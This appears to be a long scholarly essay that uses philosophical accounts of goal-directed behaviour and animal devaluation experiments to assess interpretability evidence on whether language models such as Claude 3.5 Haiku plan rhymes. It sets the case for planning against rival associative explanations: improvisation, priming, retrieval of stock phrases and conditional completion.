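The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor stated the missing connection in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). A goal explains a piece of behaviour, he argued, when the behaviour occurs because the situation is one in which the goal requires it. This is too strong as it stands, since there is often more than one way to reach a goal and none of them is strictly required. Wright's *Teleological Explanations* (1976) replaced the requirement with a tendency. On his account, a system $S$ does $B$ for the sake of $G$ if and only if

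1. $B$ tends to bring about $G$, and
2. $B$ occurs because it tends to bring about $G$.

The second clause requires that the behaviour occur because it tends to bring about the result. The ball satisfies only the first clause. Rolling left brings it to the bottom, but it rolls left because the surface slopes that way, and in the dent, where the slope no longer leads to the bottom, it still follows the slope. The wasp's inspection tends to protect her young, but on the fortieth occasion she inspects because the cricket is at the door. In both cases, the test is to separate the immediate cue from the result it normally leads to and see which of them the behaviour follows.

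"Because it tends to bring about $G$" can sound as if a future event were causing a present one. *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (2022) objects that Wright did not remove this problem for animals. The problem is less serious than it looks, because a tendency exists before any particular result does. Still, a tendency cannot move muscles by itself. Something has to connect the fact that $B$ leads to $G$ with the occurrence of $B$, and this can happen in two quite different ways.

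The connection can lie in the past. Wasps that inspected their burrows left more offspring than wasps that did not, so wasps now inspect them. Wright gave a parallel formula for functions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) summarises it, the function of a thing is $Z$ if the thing is there because it does $Z$ and $Z$ results from its being there. That idea survives in theories that base biological functions on natural selection. Learning can work the same way within one lifetime, if food that follows an action makes the animal more likely to repeat it. In each case the behaviour exists because of its earlier results, and it may continue after it has stopped producing them.

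The connection can instead lie in the present. The animal expects an action to lead to a certain result and acts on that expectation, so when the expectation changes, the action changes at once.

Wright's formula covers both behavior that occurs because of its past results and behavior that occurs because of the result expected now. The difference is decisive for language models. Training strengthens whatever improves a model's output, so we can infer that almost anything a trained model does occurs because of its results in the historical sense. If that were enough, a model that improvised its rhymes would meet the because-condition as easily as one that planned them. The claim that a model chose its words in order to reach a rhyme requires the second sense, in which the expected rhyme influences the choice of words.

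### How psychologists tested it on rats

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects a food pellet and wants one. Or earlier pellets may have built up a habit, a direct link from the sight of the lever to the movement that no longer involves the pellet. In either case, the rat will go to the lever and press it from any corner of the cage.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, found a way to distinguish them. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, with the lever unavailable, they made the rats averse to one of the two foods by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others the free food. Finally, the researchers returned the lever but delivered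 no pellets.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so none could have learned from a bad result of pressing. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now nasty. If pressing had been a habit triggered directly by the lever, the aversion would not have reduced it.

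This is a devaluation test: the experimenter makes an outcome worthless and sees whether the behaviour that produced it stops. It also meets Bennett's demand for something more than a mechanical rule, at least in part, because the lever looked the same to both groups and they responded to it differently. (Bennett did not discuss the experiment.)

The result depends on how much training the rat has had. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, found that rats trained for 100 rewarded presses passed the test, while rats trained for 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. An action that an animal first performs to get an outcome can become a habit without looking any different.

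Passing a devaluation test is not conclusive either. The lever might remind the rat of the pellet, and the memory of the pellet might revive the nausea, which then discourages pressing. The rat would press less without having represented pressing as a way of getting anything. Devaluation shows that the outcome helps produce the behaviour, but to show that the rat treats pressing as a means to the pellet, an experimenter has to change the relation between pressing and the pellet.

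In a contingency test, the experimenter keeps the outcome as desirable as before but changes which actions lead to it, for example by making the food depend on a different action, or by delivering it just as often when the rat does nothing. An animal that acts because of what its action brings about should then change what it does. Dickinson required goal-directed action to pass both tests, and argued that rats pass them.

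Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the test of goal-directedness. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a runway where the food cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as fast, so that walking towards the cup drove it away and walking away from it brought it closer. The chicks kept chasing the food. Chicks ordinarily approach food from any starting point and despite disturbances, so they would count as goal-seeking if the criteria were plasticity and persistence. But their approach depended on where the food was, not on whether approaching brought them closer to it.

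Okasha thinks the contingency test is too strict. An animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn a new causal relation, so failing the test does not prove that it has no goals. The chicks, for instance, were surely hungry for the food. The test does show whether a particular behaviour occurs because of its expected effect, which is the narrower question at issue when a model rewrites a line.

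Artificial intelligence researchers have since based a definition of agency on the same idea. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not have grown if the pipe had been wider. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse is on icy ground with cheese to one side. If the ice usually made the mouse slide in the opposite direction to its step, a mouse that was after the cheese and knew about the ice would step away from the cheese. To apply the definition, a researcher changes how actions affect outcomes and looks for a change in the policy, which is a general form of the contingency test.

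An ordinary thermostat is a doubtful case under the definition. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat still turns the unit up when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But an engineer who knew about the cooling unit would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat and its design process together do adapt. Both conclusions are inferences from the definition. A language model raises the same question. Training would have given it different habits if different words had led to good rhymes, and this can be true even if the model doesn't adapt while it writes.

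## What models wrote when the rhyme word was replaced

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers then traced the causes of "rabbit" with an attribution graph, a diagram computed from the transcoder to show which features contributed to a chosen word and how strongly. If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and the subject would have combined at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

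The path in the graph ran through the newline instead. The word "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". Those features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features strengthened features at "starving" that make the model output "rabbit". The features at the newline seem to be the ordinary ones for these words, which also respond when the model reads about a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues found no separate kind of feature for words the model is going to write.

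The researchers drew another graph from "like", the fourth word of the second line. The same "rabbit" features contributed to "like" through features that are active before comparisons ending in a noun. If the graph is right, the target word helped select a word three places before it, which is backward planning. They then tested this by steering the model itself.

### Steering with more or less of the line in place

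If the experimenter has already written the words leading to the rhyme, the model cannot vary its means of reaching it. Lindsey and colleagues steered the model at the newline and supplied three different amounts of the second line: everything up to "starving", only "His hunger was", or nothing. In most of these tests, they suppressed a feature by setting it to minus ten times its normal activity, which pushes the model's activity a long way in the opposite direction rather than just switching the feature off.

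When the line was already written up to "starving", the model could choose only the ending. Without steering, it gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing "rabbit" raised "habit" to 95%. The resulting line, "His hunger was like a starving habit", keeps the rhyme but makes little sense, because the earlier words were written to lead to "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the rhyme sound instead, the most likely endings became "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%), and the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell below a tenth of its normal level. Perrigo, in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, reports that the model wrote "jaguar" when the sound was suppressed and "habit" when the word "rabbit" was. The sound is evidently a cause of both candidate words, since both became much less active without it. When the researchers replaced the sound with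 "-ee", the most likely ending was "chimpanzee", at 42%.

With only "His hunger was" in place, the model had room to prepare for a different word. Suppressing "rabbit" now changed "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The simile was gone, and "powerful" had replaced "starving", which would not suit a habit. This is the clearest single case of changed means in the study, though it is only one completion.

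When the researchers supplied none of the second line, the model wrote all of it. They sampled 500 lines for each kind of steering and recorded the last word of each.

| Steering at the newline | Commonest last words |
|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22%, "addict" 3% |
| "rabbit" suppressed | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2%, "regret" 2% |
| "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed | "it" 30%; "gift", "bit", "hit", "lift" and "swift" 1% each |
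| "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed, "green" injected | "green" 73%, "sheen" 3%, "red" 2% |
| Rhyme sound suppressed | "blabber" 5%, "grabber" 4%, "bar" 3% |
| Rhyme sound replaced by "-ee" | "glee" 14%, "see" 5%; "be", "happy" and "free" 3% each |

With 500 samples, a share of about a third is accurate to within about four percentage points. "Rabbit" was only the third most common ending in unsteered lines, even though the model ends the line with it when it always chooses the most likely token.

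Over whole lines, suppressing "rabbit" made endings in "habit" less common too, and endings in "it" more common. Anthropic's description of the experiment, in which the model writes a new line ending in "habit" once "rabbit" is gone, is true of the line that began "His hunger was" but doesn't match this broader pattern. "Rabbit", "habit" and "it" together ended 90% of lines before the suppression and 72% after it, so the model still usually kept the rhyme, but less reliably. The 72% may overstate how often it rhymed, because some lines ending in "it" only repeat the word. "Craved it", for example, does not rhyme with "grab it", though "nabbed it" comes close.

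With both candidates suppressed, the model ended its lines with many different words. Apart from "it", no word ended more than about 1% of lines, but the most common of the rest still had the short "i" sound, which partly kept the rhyme.

Injecting "green" had the largest effect. Without the injection, four other words ended 93% of lines, so the share ending in "green" rose from at most 7% to 73%. Two sample lines are "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green" and "freeing it from the garden's green".

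The strength of the injection suggests that the earlier words helped. When the line was fixed up to "starving", the researchers injected "green" at 15 times its normal peak and also suppressed the other two words more strongly. The model then completed the line with "green" (17%), "gremlin green" (14%) or "rat's green" (10%), which makes 41% in all. When the model was free to write the whole line, an injection a third as strong produced "green" in 73% of lines. One explanation is that the new line licensed "green" and the old one did not. (This comparison is an inference from the published figures. The researchers did not design the two tests to be compared.)

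The sample lines also show that not every change in a steered line belongs to the new ending. With "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed and nothing injected, all six published samples begin in lower case with "de-", as in "delighted" or "debating". With "green" injected as well, three of the six still begin that way. Those openings cannot have been chosen to lead to "green", because they also occur without it. A fair test of what "green" changed would therefore compare lines written with and without the injection while the other two words stay suppressed. Comparing the "green" lines with the unsteered couplet makes the rewriting look more purposeful than it may be. (This, too, is an inference, from a small set of examples.)

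Four of the six "green" samples end in "sheen" or "red", but all four contain "green" earlier in the line, as in "to him it looked green and not red". The injected feature made the model write "green" even when it was not the last word. A feature merely associated with the word might have the same effect.

### Why the newline matters

Lindsey and colleagues also tested at which token steering works. They kept the line fixed up to "starving", suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, and measured the probability that the next word would be "green". The probability rose only when they steered at the newline. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it had the same role as "rabbit" in this one.

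In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an injection at "starving", immediately before the rhyme word was due, did nothing, but one at the newline six words earlier changed the ending. This counts against the idea that the whole effect came from the injection forcing the word out, because the injection should then have worked best at "starving". Jacopin did find that pattern in small open models, where the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

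The test is narrower than it looks, however. Jacopin notes that it covers a single poem and that the published result gives neither the steering strength nor the probability of "green" without steering. There is also a problem in the design. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so only steering there could remove them. At every other token, the injected "green" had to compete with a "rabbit" that was still in place. Injecting "green" at each token while keeping the other two words suppressed at the newline would separate the two effects. (The objection and the proposed test are inferences from the design.)

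### Three designs and the conditions they test

These experiments differ in what the researchers held fixed, so they test different conditions for means-end flexibility. They are easy to confuse because each ends with a rewritten line.

| Experiment | Held fixed | What the researchers changed | What varied in the result | Condition tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing "rabbit" in the carrot couplet | First line and its rhyme sound | Availability of one rhyme word | Last word and the words before it | Plasticity towards the rhyme |
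| Injecting "green" in the carrot couplet | First line | Target word | Last word and the words before it | End-dependence |
| Injecting "green" in many poems | Target word | First line | Words before "green" | Plasticity towards the word |

(The classification is an inference from the designs. Lindsey and colleagues did not use these terms.)

Suppressing "rabbit" is the closest of the three to amputating the headless frog's foot. The researchers suppressed one rhyme word and left the rhyme sound alone, and the model often used another rhyme word. Like the frog's left foot, the substitute was already available, so the model did not have to search for one. The "habit" features were active at the newline before the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and they stayed at 98% of their normal level afterwards.

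This reading assumes that the rhyme was the end and "rabbit" only a means to it. If the model was aiming at "rabbit" itself, suppressing that word removed the end, and "habit" was a new end with its own means. The result would then be a case of end-dependence.

Injecting "green" into the carrot couplet tests end-dependence more directly, with the unsteered couplet as the comparison. Anthropic was referring to this condition when it wrote that Claude can "modify its approach when the intended outcome changes".

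None of the three designs tests persistence, because the researchers steered at the newline, before the second line began, and did not intervene once the model was writing toward a target.

### "Green" and "rabbit" in 25 poems

To see whether the effect went beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. If they tried each word once on each poem, that is 35 lines out of 50, and the true rate could be from about 55% to 80%.

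One of the poems begins with the moon casting a gentle light. Unsteered, the model continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The rabbit line is the most informative because the model kept the first two words of the unsteered line but then described a scene where a rabbit could plausibly be. The paper also lists "Soft and slow like a timid hare", from a poem about rain, among the successes for "rabbit", so either the researchers accepted near equivalents or they included the example by mistake.

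The researchers had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They gave two possible reasons: the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not always plan. The second possibility affects what the 70% means. An injection could make the model write towards a word in a poem where it would otherwise have improvised. The experiment would then show what the model can do when someone supplies a target word, and leave open how often it supplies one itself. (This is an inference; the paper does not report the success rate separately for poems with and without planned-word features.)

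The lines take many different routes to the same word, but this variety does not by itself show plasticity, because second lines vary with their first lines even without steering. Unsteered, the moon poem continues with a peaceful night, and a poem about boxes of books continues with a stack that reaches the ceiling. Any process that kept to the poem's subject and ended on "green" would produce a different line for each poem, whether or not it chose the earlier words because they led to "green".

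Sommerhoff's definition requires that each response would have failed in a situation that called for a different one. The poems don't meet this requirement if the goal is only to end a line in "green", because the same line would achieve that after any first line. The first line becomes an obstacle only if the goal is a line that ends in "green" and also makes sense in that poem. To show plasticity towards that goal, an experimenter would need a baseline that shows how much the unsteered lines vary from poem to poem and which words change only when "green" is coming.

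The published samples suggest that the part of the line nearest to the target varies least. Three of the four "green" lines end with "wet and green", "vibrant and green" and "helpful and green". Three of the four lines written with "rabbit" injected finish with a comparison that begins "like a". These are stock phrases that will carry the word in almost any poem, and in the last of the "green" lines, about a bot named Claude, the phrase hardly makes sense. The subject matter varies and the final approach is nearly the same, which is the reverse of what a convincing case of varied means would look like. Eight chosen examples cannot settle the matter, but they are a reason not to read the 70% as a measure of flexibility. (This, again, is an inference from the published lines.)

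### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used their natural language autoencoder, the pair of models that turns internal activity into English and back, instead of a transcoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, explains that training rewards descriptions that allow the activity to be reconstructed accurately, whether or not they are true. The description for the couplet mentioned "rabbit" repeatedly, but it also included a false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

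The researchers edited this description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt the activity from both versions. The difference between the two reconstructions, $\Delta = \tilde{h}_{edit} - \tilde{h}_{orig}$, gave them a direction in which to steer. They added it to the activity $h$ at the newline, in a single layer:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

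The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the original activity, so a value of 0.5 adds a change half as large as the activity itself. Because $\Delta$ is a difference, whatever the two descriptions share should largely cancel out, including the false remark about the jacket. (The last point is an inference from the formula.)

Without steering, Opus 4.6 wrote the same line about a starving rabbit as Claude 3.5 Haiku. When steered, it wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. But fewer than 80% of lines ended in either word, and the researchers estimated that the steering worked about half the time overall.

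As a test of end-dependence, this is weaker than the "green" injection. The edit changed the carrot to cheese as well as the rabbit to a mouse, so it altered the model's representation of the circumstances along with the target word. A mouse might appear in the line because of the cheese. And the successful example changes little on the way to its new ending. "His hunger was like a" leads to a mouse as well as it led to a rabbit, and only the adjective is different. (Both points are inferences from the published edit and example.)

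Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried patching, which replaces the activity at the newline with the reconstruction from the edited description. In Opus 4.6 this did not change the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse", as long as they used the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. The Haiku result strengthens the case that Haiku has a planned word at the newline, because two quite different methods now support it.

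The failures in Opus 4.6 are harder to interpret. The researchers suggested that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be inaccurate. If any of these explanations is right, the steering never gave the model a clear new target, and a line that failed for that reason would be poor evidence against goal-directedness.

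Some of the failed lines tell us more than that the steering was imprecise. One of them ran "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". If the model had been writing towards "mouse" as its last word, the line should have stopped when it got there. Instead it continued to "house", the other word that the edit had introduced, and then went past that as well. Both words affected what the line was about, and neither determined where it ended. The Haiku lines in which "green" came early and another word came last have the same fault. A system that had pursued the word as an ending and fallen short would be expected to fail differently, for instance by preparing for "mouse" and finishing on "rat". (This reading is an inference; the researchers concluded only that their edit did not produce a fully coherent alternative plan.)

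A success rate, whether 50% or 70%, therefore measures how often steering changed the last word. The cases where steering failed may be better evidence of whether the word served as an end, but Lindsey and colleagues printed examples only of the successes for the 25 poems.

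## How associative completion could also produce a rewritten line

A model could write a new line ending in "green" without choosing any word because it leads to "green". Associative completion, which produces each word from learned links with whatever is already active, covers at least four processes: improvisation, priming, the retrieval of stored phrases, and conditional completion. Each should produce a different kind of line. Let $F$ be the first line, $T$ the target word, and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the words of the second line. An unsteered model gives each word the probability $p(w_i \mid F, w_{<i})$, where $w_{<i}$ is the part of the second line it has already written. The four processes differ in where $T$ enters this calculation.

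### Improvisation

In improvisation, the model draws every word before the last from $p(w_i \mid F, w_{<i})$, and $T$ affects only the last word. Injecting "green" at the newline should therefore have no effect on the line, while injecting it just before the last word should change only that word.

Improvisation could still produce a rewritten line by accident. Strong suppression at the newline disturbs the model's activity, and a disturbed model may open the line differently and then find a rhyme for whatever it has written. "Like a starving rabbit" could become "a powerful habit" in this way, with the ending chosen to suit the words and not the words to suit the ending. Such an accident cannot explain the injections, because a line knocked off course at random would hardly ever end in "green". (Both points are inferences from the definition.)

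In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed two criteria for telling improvisation from planning. Future-Token Encoding requires a feature active early in the text to have a later word among the words it most strongly promotes. To test Precursor Influence, researchers subtract that feature at an early token and let the model continue writing. The next word and at least one word between it and the later word must change, and the later word must disappear. A feature that meets the first criterion but has an effect only immediately before the later word counts as improvisation. If the later word is already in the prompt, or the steered text is gibberish, the verdict is "can't say".

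Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The circuit behind that step combined features for sounds such as "et" with features for compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". This is only one completion, and the tool for finding features came from the base version of the model, so it may fit the tuned version less well. But Jacopin also found, in tests on the same model, that steering at the newline did not change the rhyme. A couplet that rhymes and roughly makes sense is therefore not evidence of planning.

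Nainani and colleagues found that the same small model sometimes plans instead of improvising. They ran their test on 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved, and could classify 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which requires a "1" near the end of the sorting command. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

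Their criteria separate improvisation from everything else, but they do not separate the other processes from one another. Precursor Influence requires the words in between to change, not that they lead up to the later word. Any process in which an early feature for $T$ affects both $T$ and the words before it would pass. (This is an inference from the criteria.)

### Priming and stored phrases

In priming, an active feature for $T$ raises the probability of every word related to $T$, at every step:

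$$p_{\text{prime}}(w_i) \;\propto\; p(w_i \mid F, w_{<i}) \; e^{\beta\, s(w_i,\,T)}$$

Here $s(w_i, T)$ is the strength of the learned link between $w_i$ and $T$, and $\beta$ grows with the activity of the feature. While the "rabbit" feature is active, "hop", "ears", "burrow" and "rabbit" itself all become more likely. The formula does not refer to the end of the line, so a primed target should often appear too early, as "green" did in several of the lines by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The formula also gives no boost to words with no link to the target, even if they would lead up to it well.

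Priming needs a feature for the later word to be active at the newline. Research on training suggests reasons a model might have one there even if it isn't preparing anything. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguished two. In "pre-caching", the model has learned in training to compute something now because it will help with later words. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, whatever helps with the next word happens to help with later ones too. They blocked the training signal from later words back to earlier positions, and concluded that models the size of GPT-2 do little pre-caching and that larger ones do more.

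Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third reason, which they call circuit sharing. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned for one position also appears at others, where it may be useless. They trained small models on sequences that began with random symbols and continued with whichever symbol had been most common. During the random part, knowing the most common symbol so far does not help predict the next one, but the models still represented it. This representation was weakest when the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing. In a rhyming poem, "carrot" and the rhyme sound could activate a "rabbit" feature wherever they occur together, so its presence at the newline could be a by-product of circuit sharing. This application to rhymes is an inference.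 The feature could then prime the words that follow.

The model could instead be retrieving stored phrases. It has learned many word sequences that end in $T$, and an active feature for $T$ makes the words of one of them more likely. If so, only the last few words of the line should change, the same phrases should recur across poems, and the model should not prepare for a target that has no stock phrase.

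Hanna and Ameisen found a similar effect in ordinary prose. They collected features from couplets completed by the Qwen-3 models, choosing features that promote a rhyme word and are active before it appears. They raised these features to three, five or seven times their usual strength while the models continued fragments of children's stories. Raising a feature for "night" changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Raising a feature for "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

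Hanna and Ameisen suggest, with much uncertainty, that models may plan for a word by boosting short phrases that end in it. The same mechanism fits the definition of retrieval. Whether it deserves to be called planning depends on whether the model would also find its way to the word when no such phrase suits the sentence, and "in the night" suits almost any sentence. (The comparison with retrieval is an inference.)

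### Completion with the ending fixed

Conditional completion starts from the assumption that the line will end in $T$ and samples the earlier words in proportion to how well they fit that assumption. Taking "line" to mean the words before the last one, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{line} \mid T) \;\propto\; p(\text{line}) \times p(T \mid \text{line})$$

The first factor is the probability that the model would have written those words anyway. The second is the probability that $T$ would come next.

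The following numbers are invented. Suppose the second line has begun with "His hunger", and consider three ways of going on:

| Continuation | Its probability | Chance that "habit" follows | Chance that "rabbit" follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was a powerful" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| "was like a starving" | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| "made him hop to the" | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

With no ending fixed, "was a powerful" is twice as likely as "was like a starving". If the ending is fixed as "rabbit", "was like a starving" has a weight of 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 and "was a powerful" has a weight of 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, so "was like a starving" is preferred by 100 to 1. If the ending is "habit" instead, the weights are 0.000005 and 0.006, so "was a powerful" is preferred by 1,200 to 1. Multiplication alone is therefore enough to change the middle of the line when the last word changes.

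Priming could produce a different line from conditional completion. Suppose an active "rabbit" feature makes "hop" 20 times likelier but doesn't affect "powerful" or "starving", because neither is specially linked with rabbits. The weights are then 0.08 for "hop", 0.02 for "powerful" and 0.01 for "starving", so the model writes "made him hop to the". If the feature is still active at the end of the line, the result is "His hunger made him hop to the rabbit". Conditional completion gives that continuation a weight of 0.000002, a thousandth of the weight of "was like a starving", because "hop to the" rarely leads to "rabbit". If "hop" were not an option, "powerful" would still outweigh "starving", and priming would produce "a powerful rabbit".

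A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot compare whole lines in this way. It needs the formula in a form that applies to a single step, which Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, provide:

$$p(w_i \mid w_{<i}, T) \;\propto\; p(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \times p(T \mid w_{\le i})$$

The last factor is now the chance that the finished line will end in $T$, given the words up to and including $w_i$. In the invented example, excluding the continuation with "hop", the unsteered model follows "was" with "a" 67% of the time and "like" 33%. With "rabbit" fixed as the ending, it follows "was" with "like" 99% of the time, although "rabbit" is still four words away.

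That last factor is hard to compute. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that its exact value is a sum over every possible continuation of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four tokens to go, there are $10^{20}$ continuations. They therefore train a separate function to estimate the sum at each step. Their method writes several texts in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others.

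Yang and Klein built such a system for couplets in 2021, using the language model GPT2-Medium. One small network estimated whether a half-finished line would end in a given rhyme sound after a given number of syllables. A second estimated whether the line would keep the metre, and a third whether it would end a sentence. At each step, the system multiplied these estimates by GPT2-Medium's probabilities. Given the first lines of the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, it met all three requirements in 44% of cases, while GPT2-Medium alone never did.

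One of the system's lines had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable. The word "clear" would already have made sense after seven syllables, but the system wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would be the tenth: "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Yang and Klein comment that their method "naturally plans for the future". "Pretty" fills the two syllables the line needed before "clear", and no link in meaning between the two words would explain its position.

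The four processes therefore make different predictions about what a new target should do to a line. (The table collects inferences from the definitions.)

| Process | Effect of injecting a new target at the newline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvisation | None, or a random disturbance | Lines that reliably end in the new target |
| Priming | Related words throughout, and often the target itself too early | Preparation by words with no link to the target |
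| Retrieval | A stock phrase at the end, whatever the poem | Preparation many words ahead, or in fresh wording |
| Conditional completion | Any words that make the target a likely ending | New words that make the target no likelier |

A model that pursued the target as a goal would also write words that make the target a likely ending. Conditional completion is therefore the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it is the only one that predicts the same lines as goal pursuit.

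### Whether conditioning on an ending is planning

Nothing in the formula for conditional completion mentions a goal. Yet a body of work in artificial intelligence and neuroscience, known as planning as inference, treats this kind of calculation as planning. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, gave each possible action a probability in advance and then computed how probable each would be on the assumption that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. If the actions are words and the goal is a line that ends in "rabbit", this is conditional completion. (The substitution is an inference.)

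The neuroscientific version appeared in 2012, in *Planning as inference*. Botvinick and Toussaint describe an agent that first assumes its actions will bring a reward, then works backwards to the actions that make this assumption most plausible. They contrast this with habit, and classify conditioning on a future outcome as goal-directed behaviour, like that of the rats that passed the devaluation test.

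The equation of planning with conditioning has limits. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, show that the usual kinds of conditioning give poor plans when actions have uncertain results. One common kind, for instance, settles on a fixed sequence of actions and so makes no allowance for reacting to events. But when every action has a certain result and the goal is all or nothing, conditioning on success gives optimal choices. Writing a line that must end in a particular word seems to meet both requirements, since a word that the model has chosen always appears in the text and the line either ends in the target or does not. (This, too, is an inference; the paper does not discuss verse.)

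Wright's because-condition can also be used to argue that calling this process "merely associative" is a mistake. In the invented example, "was like a starving" wins because "rabbit" tends to follow it. If we swap the two probabilities in the "rabbit" column, so that "rabbit" follows "powerful" with probability 0.20 and "starving" with probability 0.001, "was a powerful" wins by 400 to 1. The choice changes with the relation between the words and the ending, which is what a contingency test is designed to detect. On this argument, a model that really performs conditional completion has passed the test that the chicks in the runway failed.

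The same mathematics can also describe inference without a goal. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, points out that systems for processing sensory signals also use conditioning, to compute the probable state of the world given what they have observed. Someone who sees a wet pavement and infers rain has conditioned on the pavement without trying to make it wet. A model with an active "rabbit" feature may likewise treat the ending as information about the text and supply the words that usually accompany it, as a reader does when filling the gap in "His hunger was … rabbit".

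A defender of planning as inference can reply that the reader only guesses, whereas the model writes the words and so brings the ending about. This reply works only if the ending depends on those words. The injected feature can also produce the ending directly: in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a strong injection of "green" often forced the word out at the end of a line written for "rabbit". The feature may therefore have two separate effects, one on the last word and one on the words before it, in the way that a falling barometer and a storm both result from low pressure. In that case the earlier words accompany the ending without being means to it. (The objection is an inference from the design of the steering experiments.)

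Another difficulty is that two different mechanisms can produce the same conditional probabilities. Yang and Klein compared their own system, which estimates at each step where a word will lead, with a GPT2-Medium model they trained on texts labelled with rhyme sound, metre and sentence ending. The GPT2-Medium model learned which words usually occur under which label, and nothing in its design estimates whether the ending will follow. It met all three requirements in 21% of the sonnet couplets, fewer than the other system but far more than chance. With enough training, both could in principle write the same lines.

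Botvinick and Toussaint's distinction between planning and habit applies here, although they were writing about animals and robots. The directly trained model has a learned link from a label to words, which resembles a habit. The two-part system has a forecast. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change which words lead to the ending and see whether the choice of words changes before any further training. Merely finding that a model's lines fit the formula for conditional completion would leave open which of the two mechanisms it uses. (The proposed test is an inference.)

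### From "accountant" to "an"

Couplets make it hard to test for priming, because almost any word in a line may be related in meaning to the last word. By contrast, when Hanna and Ameisen raised the features for an upcoming noun such as "accountant", the Qwen-3 models wrote "an" more often. Ordinary priming by meaning could not explain this, because "an" is not related in meaning to accountancy.

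Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which require "an". All the models wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Of the five models they analysed, only the one with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in at least 80% of the cases that needed it. In a typical diagram of that model's workings, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They strengthen other features that promote an article, and those produce "an". When Hanna and Ameisen instead raised an equal number of randomly chosen active features, "an" did not become more likely.

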